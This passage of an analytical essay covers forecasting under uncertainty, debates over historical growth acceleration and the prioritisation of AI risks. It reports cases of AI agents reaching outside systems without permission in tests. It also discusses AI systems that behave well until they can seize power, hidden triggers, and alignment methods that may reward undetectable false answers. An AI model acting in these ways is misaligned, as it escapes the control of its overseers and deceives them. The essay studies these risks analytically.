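Tetlock tried several ways of scoring the forecasts that gave hedgehogs more credit for foreseeing upheavals, since their defenders could say that they sometimes foresee one that every cautious person misses, and that this is worth many false alarms. The gap narrowed, but the foxes stayed ahead. His questions were mostly about the next few years in familiar kinds of politics, though, so the results don't show who would be better at forecasting a technology with no precedent. A field could also still employ hedgehogs, because a researcher devoted to one theory may develop a threat model better than anybody else, and somebody with more doubts can decide how much weight to give it.

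Foxes have a weakness too. Tetlock and the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow studied it in *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws* (2001), whose title refers to Hempel's general laws. They asked experts to judge, for each day of the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, how likely a peaceful ending had been and how likely a more violent one. Some experts judged the violent endings as a single group. Others had to *unpack* them into more specific possibilities, for instance by whether the fighting stayed local and whether anyone used nuclear weapons.

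Unpacking raised the total probability that experts gave to violence, so much that their probabilities for peace and violence added up to more than 100 per cent. Suppose an expert gives peace 80 per cent and violence 20, then considers four kinds of violence separately and gives them 12, 8, 6 and 4 per cent. Each number looks modest, but they add up to 30, which brings her total with peace to 110. Tetlock reports in his book that foxes were especially prone to this because they could imagine how almost any of the alternatives might have happened.

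Unpacking the other outcomes into specific cases can help someone who has come to see the past as inevitable take them seriously again, but it can also make her overrate them. Nobody knows the true probability of war in 1962, so the experiment can't show which estimate was closer. It does show that a planner's weights may depend on how finely she has divided her list of threats. MacAskill and Moorhouse's list, for example, has several entries for harms other than an AI takeover. Readers might give those harms less total weight if they appeared under a single heading, even though the facts would be the same.

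### Wells and the politicians of 1946

When H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913, he drew on the chemist Frederick Soddy's account of how much energy radioactive elements contain. Scientists could already observe the cause in a laboratory, and the physical generalisation was sound, so Wells could see that people might one day release this energy in a weapon.

Wells was much less successful with the details. The bombs in his novel *The World Set Free* go on exploding for years, and airmen drop them over the side by hand. After a terrible war, the novel's world leaders meet in the Alps and set up a world government, whereas the real attempt at international control, in 1945 and 1946, failed.

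Dafoe lists several things that affected that attempt, including quarrels over Eastern Europe, misunderstandings between the Americans and the Soviets, and business interest in nuclear energy. Bernard Baruch, who presented the American plan, insisted that no country should be able to veto the punishment of a violator. The Soviet Union objected to this, among other things. Wells made his forecast in 1913, before the founding of either the Soviet Union or the United Nations, where the veto existed. His forecast was a reason to take a broad danger seriously, but it couldn't have supported a detailed plan for one diplomatic crisis.

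### When broad forecasts work better

Dafoe thinks, however, that broad explanations can forecast where detailed ones fail. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, he described a long dispute over *technological determinism*, the view that technology develops largely by its own logic and shapes society as it does. Scholars who study inventions up close tend to reject this view because they find competing ideas, many dead ends, and designs, such as the bicycle's, that could easily have been different. Those who study whole centuries are more likely to accept it because they find steady trends that hardly seem to depend on anyone's decisions.

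Dafoe compares this with a science of waves in which some researchers study wind and others throw rocks into the water. Then someone announces that, everywhere she goes, the water is highest when the Moon is overhead. She can't say how the Moon moves water, but the others would be wrong to dismiss her, because her rule forecasts the tides.

His own explanation of the long trends is competition for wealth and military power. Most groups may choose to ignore a new technology, but if one group gains an advantage by using it, the others eventually have to adopt it or lose resources to that group. So we can forecast that a useful technology will spread even if we don't know who will adopt it first or what they will be thinking.

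Japan is his main example. Under the Tokugawa rulers, who governed for about 250 years, Japan restricted firearms and had little to do with the outside world. In 1853 Commodore Perry of the US Navy arrived with steamships, demonstrated his cannon and promised to come back with more ships. About fifteen years of upheaval followed, after which Japan's new leaders set out to learn everything they could about Western industry. Within decades, Japan was a major military power.

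The example supports Dafoe's mechanism, but he chose it because it was unusually clear, and he admits that most cases are less clear. He also overstates it when he says that the Japanese forgot how to make firearms, since they kept making and using some throughout the period. Timing is a greater problem for a planner. Someone who applied this theory in 1650 would have been right that Japan couldn't stay isolated forever, but it would have taken two centuries for the prediction to come true. As Dafoe's interviewer, Rob Wiblin, pointed out, Japan had much more time because of the sea than a country on the Asian steppe would have had.

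Competition is also a better guide to whether people will adopt a technology than to what the technology will do to them. A well-informed person in 1900 might have forecast that armies and businesses would want combustion engines, but would have found it much harder to foresee suburban sprawl and climate change, which Dafoe lists among the engine's effects. He says that both the direct and the indirect effects of technology are very hard to predict.

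Nuclear weapons are a harder test for a simple theory of competition. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have them in the 1970s, roughly what the theory would suggest. Fewer than ten did by the end of that decade. Defenders of the theory can explain this by pointing out that American allies already had the protection of American weapons, and that a country that built its own might have lost friends or invited an attack. This explanation is sensible, but if the theory can account equally well for countries that adopt a weapon and countries that don't, it is less useful for predicting which ones will.

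Broad forecasts are more reliable when something measurable determines how fast a field advances. Dafoe observes that researchers understood important methods for training neural networks long before these had much effect, because computing was too expensive. Once it became cheap, any graduate student could try them, so a breakthrough was unlikely to take much longer. Someone tracking the price of computing could have forecast roughly when the breakthrough would come, but not which laboratory would make it.

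### Weights that history can support

A planner can therefore put more weight on a broad class of scenarios than on any detailed scenario within it. She might be fairly confident that rival armies will adopt a technology that wins battles, and still have no good reason to prefer one scenario for how the next war begins. If she gives the whole class a probability of 40 per cent, she has to divide that 40 per cent among all the scenarios in it, including those nobody has written yet.

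She should also break down her favourite scenario in as much detail as its rivals, and make all her weights add up to 100. If a weight changes a lot when she merges or splits items on her list, she doesn't know it very precisely, and it would be more honest to give a range.

If the council comes to distrust the local history it used to set its weights, it should make the weights more equal. That would change how it divides its effort only if the returns to effort fall quickly, as is also true of the chance that it had the weights backwards.

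The council can learn how far to trust its history only if it makes forecasts that could turn out wrong. Each autumn, it could write down how likely it thinks a flood is that winter and what it expects the river gauges to show. Once a flood comes, people will probably remember having expected it, so the written forecast will be the only reliable record of what they thought.

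## A test case: why growth accelerated and whether it will again

Nobody can check a forecast of the next century's economic growth within a year, as the town council can with a flood forecast, so growth forecasters have to rely heavily on their explanation of past growth.

World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, whereas the earliest doublings probably took thousands of years. Hardly anyone disputes this acceleration. One explanation is a feedback loop that has been running since prehistory. Another is that the economy has passed through separate regimes, and that the Industrial Revolution was a shift from one to another. Which is right matters to anyone planning for sudden, dangerous change, because if the feedback loop is still running, history gives us reason to expect another great acceleration.

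### More people, more ideas

The economist Michael Kremer set out a version of the feedback explanation in 1993. A larger population contains more people who might think of a better plough, and every farmer can use that idea at once, even though only one can use a given plough at a time. Until about 1800 most people lived barely above subsistence, so extra food mainly led to more people rather than richer ones, and the larger population had still more ideas. In Kremer's figures, which go back a million years, a population twice as large tended to grow at about twice the percentage rate.

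Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, applied the same reasoning to gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, from 10,000 BC to 2019. Without its random shocks and depreciation, his equation is

g = s × y^B

where g is the growth rate, y is output, s is a constant, and B measures how strongly growth depends on the size of the economy. If B is 0, size makes no difference. An economy growing at 3 per cent then goes on growing at 3 per cent and doubles about every 23 years. If B is 1, as Kremer found for population, doubling the economy also doubles its growth rate. Roodman's preferred estimate for output was about 0.55, which means that each doubling raises the growth rate by 46 per cent.

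Suppose growth is now 3 per cent and B is 0.55. The next doubling takes about 19 years, the one after that 13, then 9, then 6. Each takes about two thirds as long as the one before, so the total never exceeds a fixed limit, just as a half plus a quarter plus an eighth never exceeds one. The limit is

1/(B × g) = 1/(0.55 × 0.03), or about 61 years

An infinite number of doublings fits into those 61 years, so output becomes infinite. Any B above 0 has the same result, but it takes longer when B is smaller, and would take 333 years with B at 0.1.

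Roodman's full model gives an earlier median date, 2047, only 28 years after his data end. To reach infinity that soon, the simple equation would need growth of about 6.5 per cent now, nearly twice the actual rate. The full model gives an earlier date because it starts from the growth that history would predict for an economy of today's size, and actual growth has been well below that.

### What the infinity indicates

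Roodman doesn't believe output will become infinite, although his fitted model gives only about one chance in 10⁶⁹ that it won't. The model assumes that every improvement spreads instantly, while real inventions take time to adopt. It also keeps people's investment habits fixed however much their circumstances change, and it leaves out the limited supply of energy from the sun and the Earth's interior. When Roodman added natural resources that economic activity uses up, simulated output rose sharply and then fell almost to zero.

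An equation that produces an infinity has usually been applied outside the conditions it describes. In a less technical account for Open Philanthropy, the funder where he worked, Roodman took the infinities as a sign that the human economy is unstable. It might grow explosively, most plausibly because of AI, or collapse. This is a much weaker claim than "infinity in 2047", but it still conflicts with the usual expectation that world growth will settle at 2.5 per cent a year or less.

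Such projections have been wrong before. In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues extended two thousand years of population figures and, partly as a joke, predicted an infinite population on Friday 13 November 2026. Population growth peaked at 2.1 per cent a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020. In most of the world, people who grew richer had fewer children, so extra output no longer produced extra people. This broke Kremer's loop, and a forecaster who only extended the curve could not have predicted it.

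### Separate regimes

In 2000, the economist Robin Hanson offered a different account, describing economic history as a series of growth modes: hunting, farming and industry. Each mode grows at its own steady rate, and a faster one starts small and eventually outgrows its predecessor. In a passage quoted in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, Hanson wrote that if the next change resembled the earlier ones, the world could within a century enter a mode in which the economy doubles every two weeks or less.

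Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, defended a looser version, in which the Industrial Revolution was a one-off transition. In this version, a barrier fell or a new feedback began, and growth moved from slow to fast over a few centuries. In economic historian Robert Allen's account, for example, expanding trade made English wages unusually high while coal was unusually cheap, so it paid to build machines that saved labour by burning fuel. Those machines made further invention profitable, and the process spread abroad.

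If Allen is right that Lancashire industrialised because of high wages and cheap coal, we can infer very little from that about the twenty-first century, including what AI will do. People who believe in regimes can therefore accept the same account of 1800 and still disagree about the future. Hanson expected another jump. Someone else could expect the industrial regime to continue at its present rate, and a reader of Garfinkel's post suggested that growth will fade as we run out of transformative inventions.

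### Garfinkel's objections

Garfinkel's main complaint was about the data. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population estimates between 10,000 BC and 400 BC came from a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Errors in such figures can reverse the conclusion. If there were 4 million people in 10,000 BC, 170 million in AD 1 and 425 million in 1500, population growth accelerated from about 0.04 per cent a year in the earlier period to 0.06 per cent in the later one. But if the true figure for AD 1 was 50 per cent higher, growth slowed from about 0.04 per cent a year to 0.03 per cent.

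Some of the figures were also produced partly by assuming the theory that people use them to test. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* used estimates by the economist Brad De Long to find that growth rates rose roughly in line with the size of the economy. But De Long had filled in ancient incomes partly by assuming that faster population growth meant higher income. Roodman avoided that method, though he had to assume that income per person rose along with population between the few dates with estimates. He also tried making all his ancient figures much lower or much higher, and B stayed between about 0.49 and 0.62, so consistently guessing too high or too low wouldn't change the result much. This check is less reassuring about separate errors that happen to create a trend.

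Garfinkel also thought the curve fitted poorly. He ran a regression on population estimates that stopped at 1700, so that the Industrial Revolution couldn't influence the result, and got a range for B of roughly −0.2 to 0.5. Roodman objected that Garfinkel was mostly testing whether B equals 1, while the future depends on whether it exceeds 0. Garfinkel accepted this. His range easily excludes Kremer's value of 1, but it includes both 0.4, at which an economy growing at 3 per cent a year would reach infinite output in 83 years, and 0, at which it never would. The data therefore give a forecaster little reason to favour either outcome.

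Roodman's own tests also counted against the simplest feedback explanation. He fitted his model to the data up to 1700 and simulated what might have followed. Actual output in 1820 was at about the 95th percentile of the simulations. He repeated the exercise for later dates, and output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile. But since about 1960, growth has been slower and steadier than the model predicts. Roodman conceded that growth may accelerate in episodes, and he gave significant weight to the possibility that they are all behind us.

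Defenders of the feedback explanation can call the recent slowdown a pause, since earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation. They may be right, but if they treat a sixty-year shortfall as noise, nobody is likely to be able to refute their theory in their lifetime.

The remaining objection was that Kremer gave innovation too large a role in early growth. Much of China's growth between AD 200 and 1800 seems to have come from new crops, first a fast-ripening rice and later plants from the Americas, and from draining marshes, terracing hills and widening markets. Roodman replied that economists count institutions and culture as "technology" too, because these affect how much a society gets from its land and labour. More people might mean more societies trying different arrangements and copying the ones that work. This defence keeps the equation, but "ideas" now covers nearly everything,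 so it is harder to check whether ideas caused the growth.

The location of the Industrial Revolution is also hard for Kremer's theory to explain. China was about as advanced as Britain and had roughly thirty times as many people, yet Britain industrialised first. If population drove invention, China would have been the more likely place. The usual answer is that chance decides where a takeoff begins, and the theory predicts only that one will begin somewhere.

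### Why the sudden takeoff doesn't settle it

World output was almost flat for millennia, then rose steeply from around 1800. *A Simple Combinatorial Model of World Economic History* (Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues, 2018) shows that this pattern can arise without any change in the underlying process. The model assumes that people make new goods by modifying old ones or combining up to four of them, and that a small, fixed share of these attempts succeeds. Ten goods give 210 possible groups of four, but a hundred goods give nearly four million, so invention is slow for a very long time and then accelerates sharply. Koppl and colleagues chose their parameters to fit the historical record, so the model's fit is no evidence that history worked this way. But it does mean that we can't infer from the shape of the graph whether a new regime began.

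Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, defended continuous acceleration in his comments on Garfinkel's post. He agreed that the data before 1500 were very poor, so the two disagreed largely about what to assume without good evidence. Christiano thought people should fall back on the simplest explanation, and a single process with random ups and downs seemed simpler to him than three regimes with two unexplained jumps. Garfinkel found it harder to believe that one equation with a few fixed numbers could describe foragers, rice farmers and factory workers.

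A rough calculation shows how much such assumptions can matter. Suppose there have been two major accelerations in the past 12,000 years, farming and industry. If an acceleration is equally likely in any year, the chance of another in the next century is under 2 per cent. But the economy has doubled only about fifteen or sixteen times since 10,000 BC, and at 3 per cent growth it will double more than four times in the next century. If an acceleration is equally likely during each doubling, as Christiano's approach suggests, the chance is a little over 40 per cent. Both estimates rest on the same two events, which are far too few for us to tell whether to measure the rate of accelerations per year or per doubling.

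### What AI adds

AI might restore the link that was lost when people began to have fewer children. An economy with AI systems that can do research could turn extra output into extra researchers by building more computers, without waiting for children to grow up. More ideas would again raise output, which would pay for more researchers to produce ideas. In the Cold Takes note, Holden Karnofsky points out that this argument comes from standard growth theory and would still hold if the historical curve turned out to be wrong, although he would then find the whole case somewhat weaker. Tom Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy similarly found no good economic reason to rule out transformative AI this century.

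More recent work depends less on ancient population figures. MacAskill and Moorhouse, for example, based their forecast of a compressed century on AI systems doing research rather than on a trend extrapolated from the Stone Age. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes a loop inside the AI industry in which AI systems add to the research workforce, and the larger workforce builds better systems that add to it again. According to the paper, shortages of computing power for experiments or of data for training could slow progress.

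A feedback loop of this kind can still slow down. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists energy, hardware, human decisions and diminishing returns among the things that might restrain it. Suppose each improvement in AI makes research 10 per cent more productive. Progress then slows down if the next improvement is 15 per cent harder to find, but speeds up if it is only 5 per cent harder. When progress speeds up, it can do so again at the next step.

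*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models this threshold mathematically and concludes that fast progress is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence that AI development has become self-sustaining. A company can advance quickly because it keeps hiring people and buying chips, even while its feedback stays below the threshold. Another could already have crossed the threshold without visibly accelerating, because better systems take time to affect the research that produces their successors.

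In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Cunningham and colleagues derive a closely related threshold for self-sustaining acceleration. For the version of their model that includes feedback through the wider economy, they leave an empirical estimate of the threshold to later work. Such an estimate would help a forecaster more than better population figures for 10,000 BC, but it would be of little use in the dispute about the past. Even if AI did produce explosive growth, Roodman could say the old feedback had resumed, and Garfinkel could say a new regime had begun.

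The historical evidence counts against a single smooth feedback process more than it supports any particular account of growth regimes. Growth in the nineteenth century was faster than Roodman's model predicts, and growth since 1960 has been slower. The figures before 1500 are too poor to support either view.

The feedback explanation gives a planner reason to put more weight on scenarios of very fast change, even before she knows anything about AI. Under the regime explanation, that weight depends mostly on evidence about the technology. Suppose she puts the chance of explosive growth this century at 60 per cent if the feedback explanation is right and 10 per cent if the regime explanation is right. If she thinks the two equally likely, her overall figure is 35 per cent. If she gives the feedback explanation only one chance in five, her overall figure is 20 per cent. Now suppose she learns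 something about AI that raises her estimate under the regime explanation from 10 per cent to 50. Her overall figure becomes 55 per cent in the first case and 52 in the second, so the dispute over the Industrial Revolution no longer makes much difference to her estimate.

She would also be unwise to wait for a warning in the figures for world output. Under the feedback equation, output would double in 19, then 13, then 9 years, which would be hard to miss. But a new regime could start in a small part of the economy and barely affect the total at first. Christiano gave the example of an automated sector that doubles every year or two. By the time it made up a tenth of the economy, it would be adding about five percentage points to annual growth, and a year or two later it would be adding ten. To notice such a sector earlier, governments would have to know how much of its own research each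 AI company has automated. Getting that information is the first recommendation to policymakers in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*

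## AI risk research: where effort goes and where remedies conflict

A planner who has estimated the chance of explosive growth still has to ask what harm it could bring, and AI researchers disagree about that too. Whether the whole field plans around one danger, a superintelligence that escapes human control, depends on who counts as part of the field and how one classifies their work.

### What researchers expected to go wrong

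*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021) reports the responses of 75 researchers in AI safety and governance, out of 135 contacted in August 2020. They were asked to suppose that AI had led to an existential catastrophe, and to estimate how likely each of five scenarios was to have caused it. In one, a single hostile AI system quickly becomes able to dominate the world. In another, developers accidentally train many AI systems to seek influence, and people lose control of the future to them. In a third, AI systems pursue easily measured goals instead of what people care about. The other two were a war made worse by AI and deliberate misuse. Respondents could also choose "other scenarios".

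The median probability for each of the five scenarios was between 10 and 12.5 per cent, and for "other" it was 20 per cent. Individual answers varied widely. For every scenario, at least one person gave a probability of 70 per cent or more, while nearly two thirds of respondents gave at least three of the scenarios no more than a 10 per cent chance each. Most respondents also had little confidence in their answers, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

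Three of the five scenarios involve misaligned AI taking control from people, and the median respondent gave those three a combined probability of 50 per cent. Grouped together, the three make misaligned AI look dominant, but none of them does alone. Giving misaligned AI three entries and war only one may have raised that total through the unpacking effect that Tetlock and Lebow found.

The survey did not measure how researchers divided their effort, only what they believed. Its organisers noted that by 2020 the scenario with a single superintelligence had received far more scrutiny than the others, although respondents thought it about as likely. Since entering the field, 69 per cent of respondents had lowered their estimate of its likelihood.

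The question was also confusing. The organisers meant it to include catastrophes that better use of AI would have prevented, such as a nuclear war that an aligned AI system could have stopped. One respondent later recalled not knowing whether to count them.

*Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024) reports on interviews with 17 AI safety experts, which McLean conducted for the research organisation FAR.AI between March 2023 and February 2024. Seven of them found takeover by misaligned AI at least somewhat convincing, and two explicitly rejected it. McLean warns that the other eight did not necessarily disagree, since he didn't cover every topic with everyone. Nora Belrose put the chance of a takeover at around 1 per cent and was more worried about extreme, permanent inequality, which she put at around 5 per cent. Gillian Hadfield feared that AI systems that couldn't follow social and legal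 rules would destroy people's trust in banks, courts and other institutions. Four interviewees leaned towards the view that events would be too complicated for any simple story.

McLean also asked what mistakes the AI safety community had made. Nine people said it relied too much on abstract theoretical arguments, and eight said it was too insular. Six criticised how it communicated with the public. Five thought it was probably bad that concern about safety had helped create the leading AI companies, which now compete with each other. Four said people deferred too much to a few prominent thinkers.

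Insularity and deference would help keep a threat model dominant, because people who read the same few writers and seldom meet outsiders hear less about other dangers. But the early concentration was partly justified. Evan Hubinger pointed out that researchers relied on theory when they had no capable general-purpose models to experiment on. Jamie Bernardi said stories about AI takeover had led to a kind of safety testing that would otherwise have been missing from safety standards.

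McLean couldn't interview anyone from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, so he may have understated support for the takeover scenario. But everyone he interviewed already took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously, so he wouldn't have heard from people who think the field is worried about the wrong kind of harm.

### Counting papers and people

A paper showing that slightly corrupted images make a classifier fail would belong to the largest group in Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's review of AI safety research, but Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, would not count it as safety research.

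Silva used language models to assign each of 69,290 papers from ten major conferences, held between 2020 and 2025, to a single class based on its title and abstract. The "safety" class covered work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against dangers such as misuse and loss of control. Work on the reliability of narrower systems had a separate class, and work on harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy came under "ethics". By this definition, 2,182 papers were about safety. Their share of all papers rose from 0.5 per cent in 2020 to 6.4 per cent in 2025, and they overtook ethics papers.

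Silva argues that this definition of safety determines whose suffering counts as a catastrophe and whose counts as mere bias. Only 11 per cent of the safety papers mentioned direct harms to society, compared with 78 per cent of the ethics papers, and only eight safety papers mentioned race. The sorting rule must explain some of this gap, because a paper mainly about racial discrimination would be classed as ethics by definition. But safety papers could still have mentioned race in passing, and hardly any did.

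AI safety and AI ethics researchers, like their papers, are largely separate. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) studied 6,442 papers and found that over 80 per cent of collaborations stayed within safety or within ethics. The two groups could be counted as one field that already has a portfolio, but because they rarely work together, they are unlikely to notice when a remedy from one group worsens a problem the other studies.

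*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) sorts safety research more finely. Within the broad category of "domain-specific risks", it counts 154 occurrences of risks from AI systems deployed in the physical world, 40 of new or more effective cyberattacks, 21 of biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, and 20 of political destabilisation and AI-assisted coups. Most of these occurrences concern physical systems such as robots, so a reader who saw only the broad category might overestimate how much researchers study coups and weapons. The paper counts 114 occurrences of the slow accumulation of systemic risks, which Kasirzadeh wanted people to study more.

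Staff counts have a similar problem. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 600 full-time equivalents work on technical AI safety and 500 on non-technical work, up from about 300 and 100 in 2022. Non-technical work has grown much faster, which fits Zwetsloot and Dafoe's wish for more social scientists. But the estimate doesn't show which dangers those people work on. One commenter on the analysis points out that technical topics such as alignment and robustness cover both misalignment and misuse. Another commenter's organisation had 25 people in the count, although they worked on a very broad range of topics in governance, ethics and the humanities.

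Much of this research applies to more than one danger. A method for reading a neural network's internal states could reveal hidden goals or show whether somebody has tampered with the network. Counting such a method under only one danger would make the field look more specialised than it is.

### What companies and experts cover

Companies' published policies are easier to classify because each one names the dangers it covers. Shah and colleagues' plan for Google DeepMind, for example, covers only misuse and misalignment. They leave out structural risks partly because each often needs its own approach. A danger can therefore go without a plan because it takes too many forms.

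*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined the policies that twelve AI companies had published for managing catastrophic risks. Nine of the twelve covered two to four kinds of danger. These typically included cyberattacks and biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons, and some companies added harmful manipulation or loss of control. Most companies did not explain what they had left out.

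Cohere did explain why it excluded AI systems that act or copy themselves without human control. One reason it gave was that studies of such systems often lacked clear threat models or developed methods. This reasoning resembles Schelling's loop of neglect. None of the twelve companies committed to a process for finding new kinds of danger, so their policies offer no obvious way out of the loop.

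Stelling and colleagues graded what companies had written, and a company may do more or less than it writes. They also assessed a version of Anthropic's policy that the company replaced in February 2026. Their list of four suggested domains doesn't include the seizure of power by a small group, so a company could cover the whole list without addressing that risk.

That omission may follow from the way companies test for danger. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) write in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that publicly available attempts to estimate AI risk mostly measure what a model can do. They argue that a capability is a source of risk, and that the harm also depends on who uses it and how. Capability tests are useful when a terrorist's main obstacle is lack of expertise, but much less useful for detecting a coup, because a model would get the same score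 before and after a faction took control of it.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) covers a wider range of risks than most companies do. It groups them into misuse, malfunctions, and systemic risks from widespread use of AI. The list is not meant to be exhaustive, and it can include risks that are neither likely nor severe, so its breadth is weak evidence of how experts would divide a budget.

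An AI-assisted coup also shows how hard it would be to combine these sources. It would fit the International AI Safety Report's definition of misuse, since somebody would be deliberately using AI to cause harm, but *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a chapter of an AI safety textbook, treats concentration of power as a systemic risk. The totals for "misuse" under two such schemes could therefore differ even if both covered the same research.

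Classification also affects who gets credit for foreseeing an event. OpenAI and Anthropic both reported in 2026 that AI agents had reached outside systems without permission during tests. People who worry about AI takeover had long expected AI systems to exceed their limits, but engineers who worry about badly designed tests could say they had expected it too. Shah and colleagues would call such an incident misalignment if the system in some sense knew its developers would object, and a mistake if it did not. Their plan leaves mistakes out, so it would cover the incident only if it counted as misalignment.

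### Control and distribution

A field that works on several dangers has to check whether its remedies interfere with each other. For example, a town council might lock the only key to its reservoir gates in the mayor's safe to keep vandals from opening them. But then the engineer couldn't open the gates when the mayor was away, and nobody could stop the mayor from flooding a rival's fields.

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, sees the same difficulty in AI. In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), he imagines that the arrival of very capable AI has gone badly. The possible causes he considers are catastrophic misuse, loss of control to misaligned AI, a takeover by a few people, and a shift of power towards authoritarian countries. He thinks the most likely bad outcome is a "hot mess", a combination of smaller failures with no single cause.

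Some of these dangers are reasons for more control. Governments could restrict the best models to trusted users, keep AI research secret and limit the release of models that anyone can download. Others are reasons for wider distribution, so that no small group has a decisive advantage and outsiders can see what governments and companies are doing. Restricting access makes it harder for a terrorist to get help from AI, but it gives the few who still have access more power over everyone else. Wide distribution does the reverse. Barak rejects both extremes, but he is particularly worried about concentration of power and prefers narrow restrictions aimed at specific, measurable risks.

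This preference is reasonable, but it doesn't treat the two dangers equally. Barak worries that a small group might use AI to seize power, even though nobody knows how to measure the chance of that. If he can act on that danger without measuring it, people who fear engineered pandemics can ask to do the same. Barak also works for a company that sells access to powerful models, although he writes that his opinions are his own.

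McLean's interviewees disagreed about whether companies should release AI models openly. Belrose wanted open release because she feared that a small elite would otherwise control AI. Another interviewee considered the misuse of open models an existential threat.

Ngo explains such disagreements by the size of the actors people fear. People who worry mainly about small groups, such as terrorists, see danger in decentralised AI, while those who worry about large actors, such as governments, see danger in centralised AI. Ngo points out that armed forces have probably built most of the worst biological weapons, although these weapons are usually discussed as a danger from small groups, which suggests restricting open models. A state will have powerful AI whether or not anyone releases it openly, and open models might help its potential victims defend themselves. We therefore cannot tell whether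 a restriction would help just by knowing that a danger is "misuse".

Ngo proposes planning against *misaligned coalitions*, groups of people and AI systems that try to gain power illegitimately. Often it wouldn't matter whether the people or the AI systems were in charge. He thinks many technical remedies would work in either case. For instance, detecting a model that will suddenly turn against its developers is much like detecting one in which somebody has planted a hidden trigger.

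Some technical remedies may still conflict. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) examines whether techniques that reduce the risk of takeover by making AI systems easier to steer also make them more useful to people with bad intentions. It concludes that this is an empirical question, and that a technique might be worth using even if it increased misuse. It also recommends that technical papers on alignment include a short assessment of how malicious people could exploit their methods. This would take very little effort and might help researchers notice a conflict before anyone adopted the technique.

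### One restriction in four scenarios

Suppose that governments allow only AI companies, their own agencies and a few approved customers to use the most capable models.

The restriction helps most against misuse, especially biological weapons. Barak thinks a lack of information may hold back attackers more with these than with other weapons of mass destruction. But open models keep improving, so he expects restrictions only to give people time to screen orders for synthetic DNA, detect outbreaks early and prepare to make vaccines quickly. He is less keen on restrictions against cyberattacks, because he expects AI to help defenders more than attackers in the long run. A small hospital that can't afford security staff could use AI to install updates and watch its network all night. Unless the hospital was an approved customer, it would have to use a weaker model while its attackers looked for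 a stolen or foreign model.

Restricting public access has a mixed effect on the risk from misaligned AI. A system with fewer users and fewer connections to the outside world has fewer chances to do harm. But companies would still use their best models for AI research, and governments would use them for national security. Barak considers these the riskiest uses, and he thinks failures are more likely to go unnoticed when outsiders can't examine the system. In *AI 2027*, the dangerous system does its damage while working for the company that built it, so a ban on public access wouldn't have stopped it. With public access, millions of users would find many ordinary faults, but they might learn very little about a system that behaved well until it had a chance to take power.

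The restriction looks worst if the danger is a seizure of power. Officials and executives would have better AI than the courts, legislators and journalists who are supposed to keep them in check. Barak doesn't think we should rely on the AI to refuse, because a model in a secure government facility may be given too little of a plan to detect that it is helping with a coup. He would rather give strong models to the people who oversee the government. A restriction would therefore be much less dangerous if courts and newspapers were among the approved users, although the government might be the one approving them.

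Tighter control doesn't always concentrate power. *AI 2040 Plan A*, a proposal from the AI Futures Project, calls for complete transparency about research and for broad access to AI. Barak mentions it in discussing a pause in AI development, and was pleasantly surprised by it.

People could also lose influence gradually, without anyone seizing power. In a scenario that Daniel Filan described to McLean, AI systems run an economy that hardly needs people, and eventually it stops making sense for people to be in charge. Restricted access might slow this down by keeping the best AI out of most workplaces, but most people could still lose their influence if a few institutions used restricted models for all the most important decisions. Wide distribution, which protects people from a small group seizing power, could speed up the loss, since each company would have to adopt AI to keep up with its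 competitors.

Whether the restriction is worthwhile therefore depends on how much weight each risk gets. Suppose misuse accounts for 8 points of risk and seizure of power for 3. A restriction that cuts the risk from misuse by a quarter and raises the risk of seizure of power by half lowers the total by half a point. If seizure of power accounts for 5 points, the same restriction raises the total by half a point. A narrower rule, such as one limiting only detailed help with dangerous viruses, might remove nearly as much of the risk from misuse while adding very little to the risk of seizure of power. People who disagree about the weights could support the narrower rule.

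### Alignment methods that fail together

Barak recommends some measures that he expects to help in most scenarios, including better technical safety. Even technical safety research can have many projects but less variety than it seems. Safety engineers often use *defence in depth*, combining several protections so that one can work when another fails. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, ask how far this applies to alignment. If ten methods each fail 10 per cent of the time, independently of one another, all ten will fail together only once in ten billion cases. If they always fail under the same conditions, they will fail together 10 per cent of the time, and using all ten will be no safer than using one.

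Dung and Mai compared seven methods with seven conditions that might make them fail. Three of the methods are cheap and fit easily into the way companies already train AI. In the first, people rate a model's answers, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. In the second, an AI system rates the answers according to written principles. In the third, a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. These three methods share almost all their weaknesses. They all rely on the assumptions that judging an answer is easier than producing it and that a model that learns to behave well in training will continue to do so elsewhere. All three may reward a model for false answers that neither people nor AI judges can recognise as false.

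Three methods that share an assumption give less protection than three independent ones. Suppose each method fails 10 per cent of the time. If the failures were independent, all three would fail together once in a thousand cases. But suppose half of each method's failures have the same cause, a 5 per cent chance that the judges can't recognise bad answers. All three then fail together about 5 per cent of the time, some fifty times as often. Adding a fourth method that relied on the same judgement would make almost no difference. Adding one that failed 30 per cent of the time, but for unrelated reasons, would reduce the overall failure rate to about 1.5 per cent.

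The same problem would arise if all three of Krakovna's research teams chose the most likely assumption. Similarly, if the town built three embankments, one behind another, from a clay that softens after four days under water, it could lose them all in the same week.

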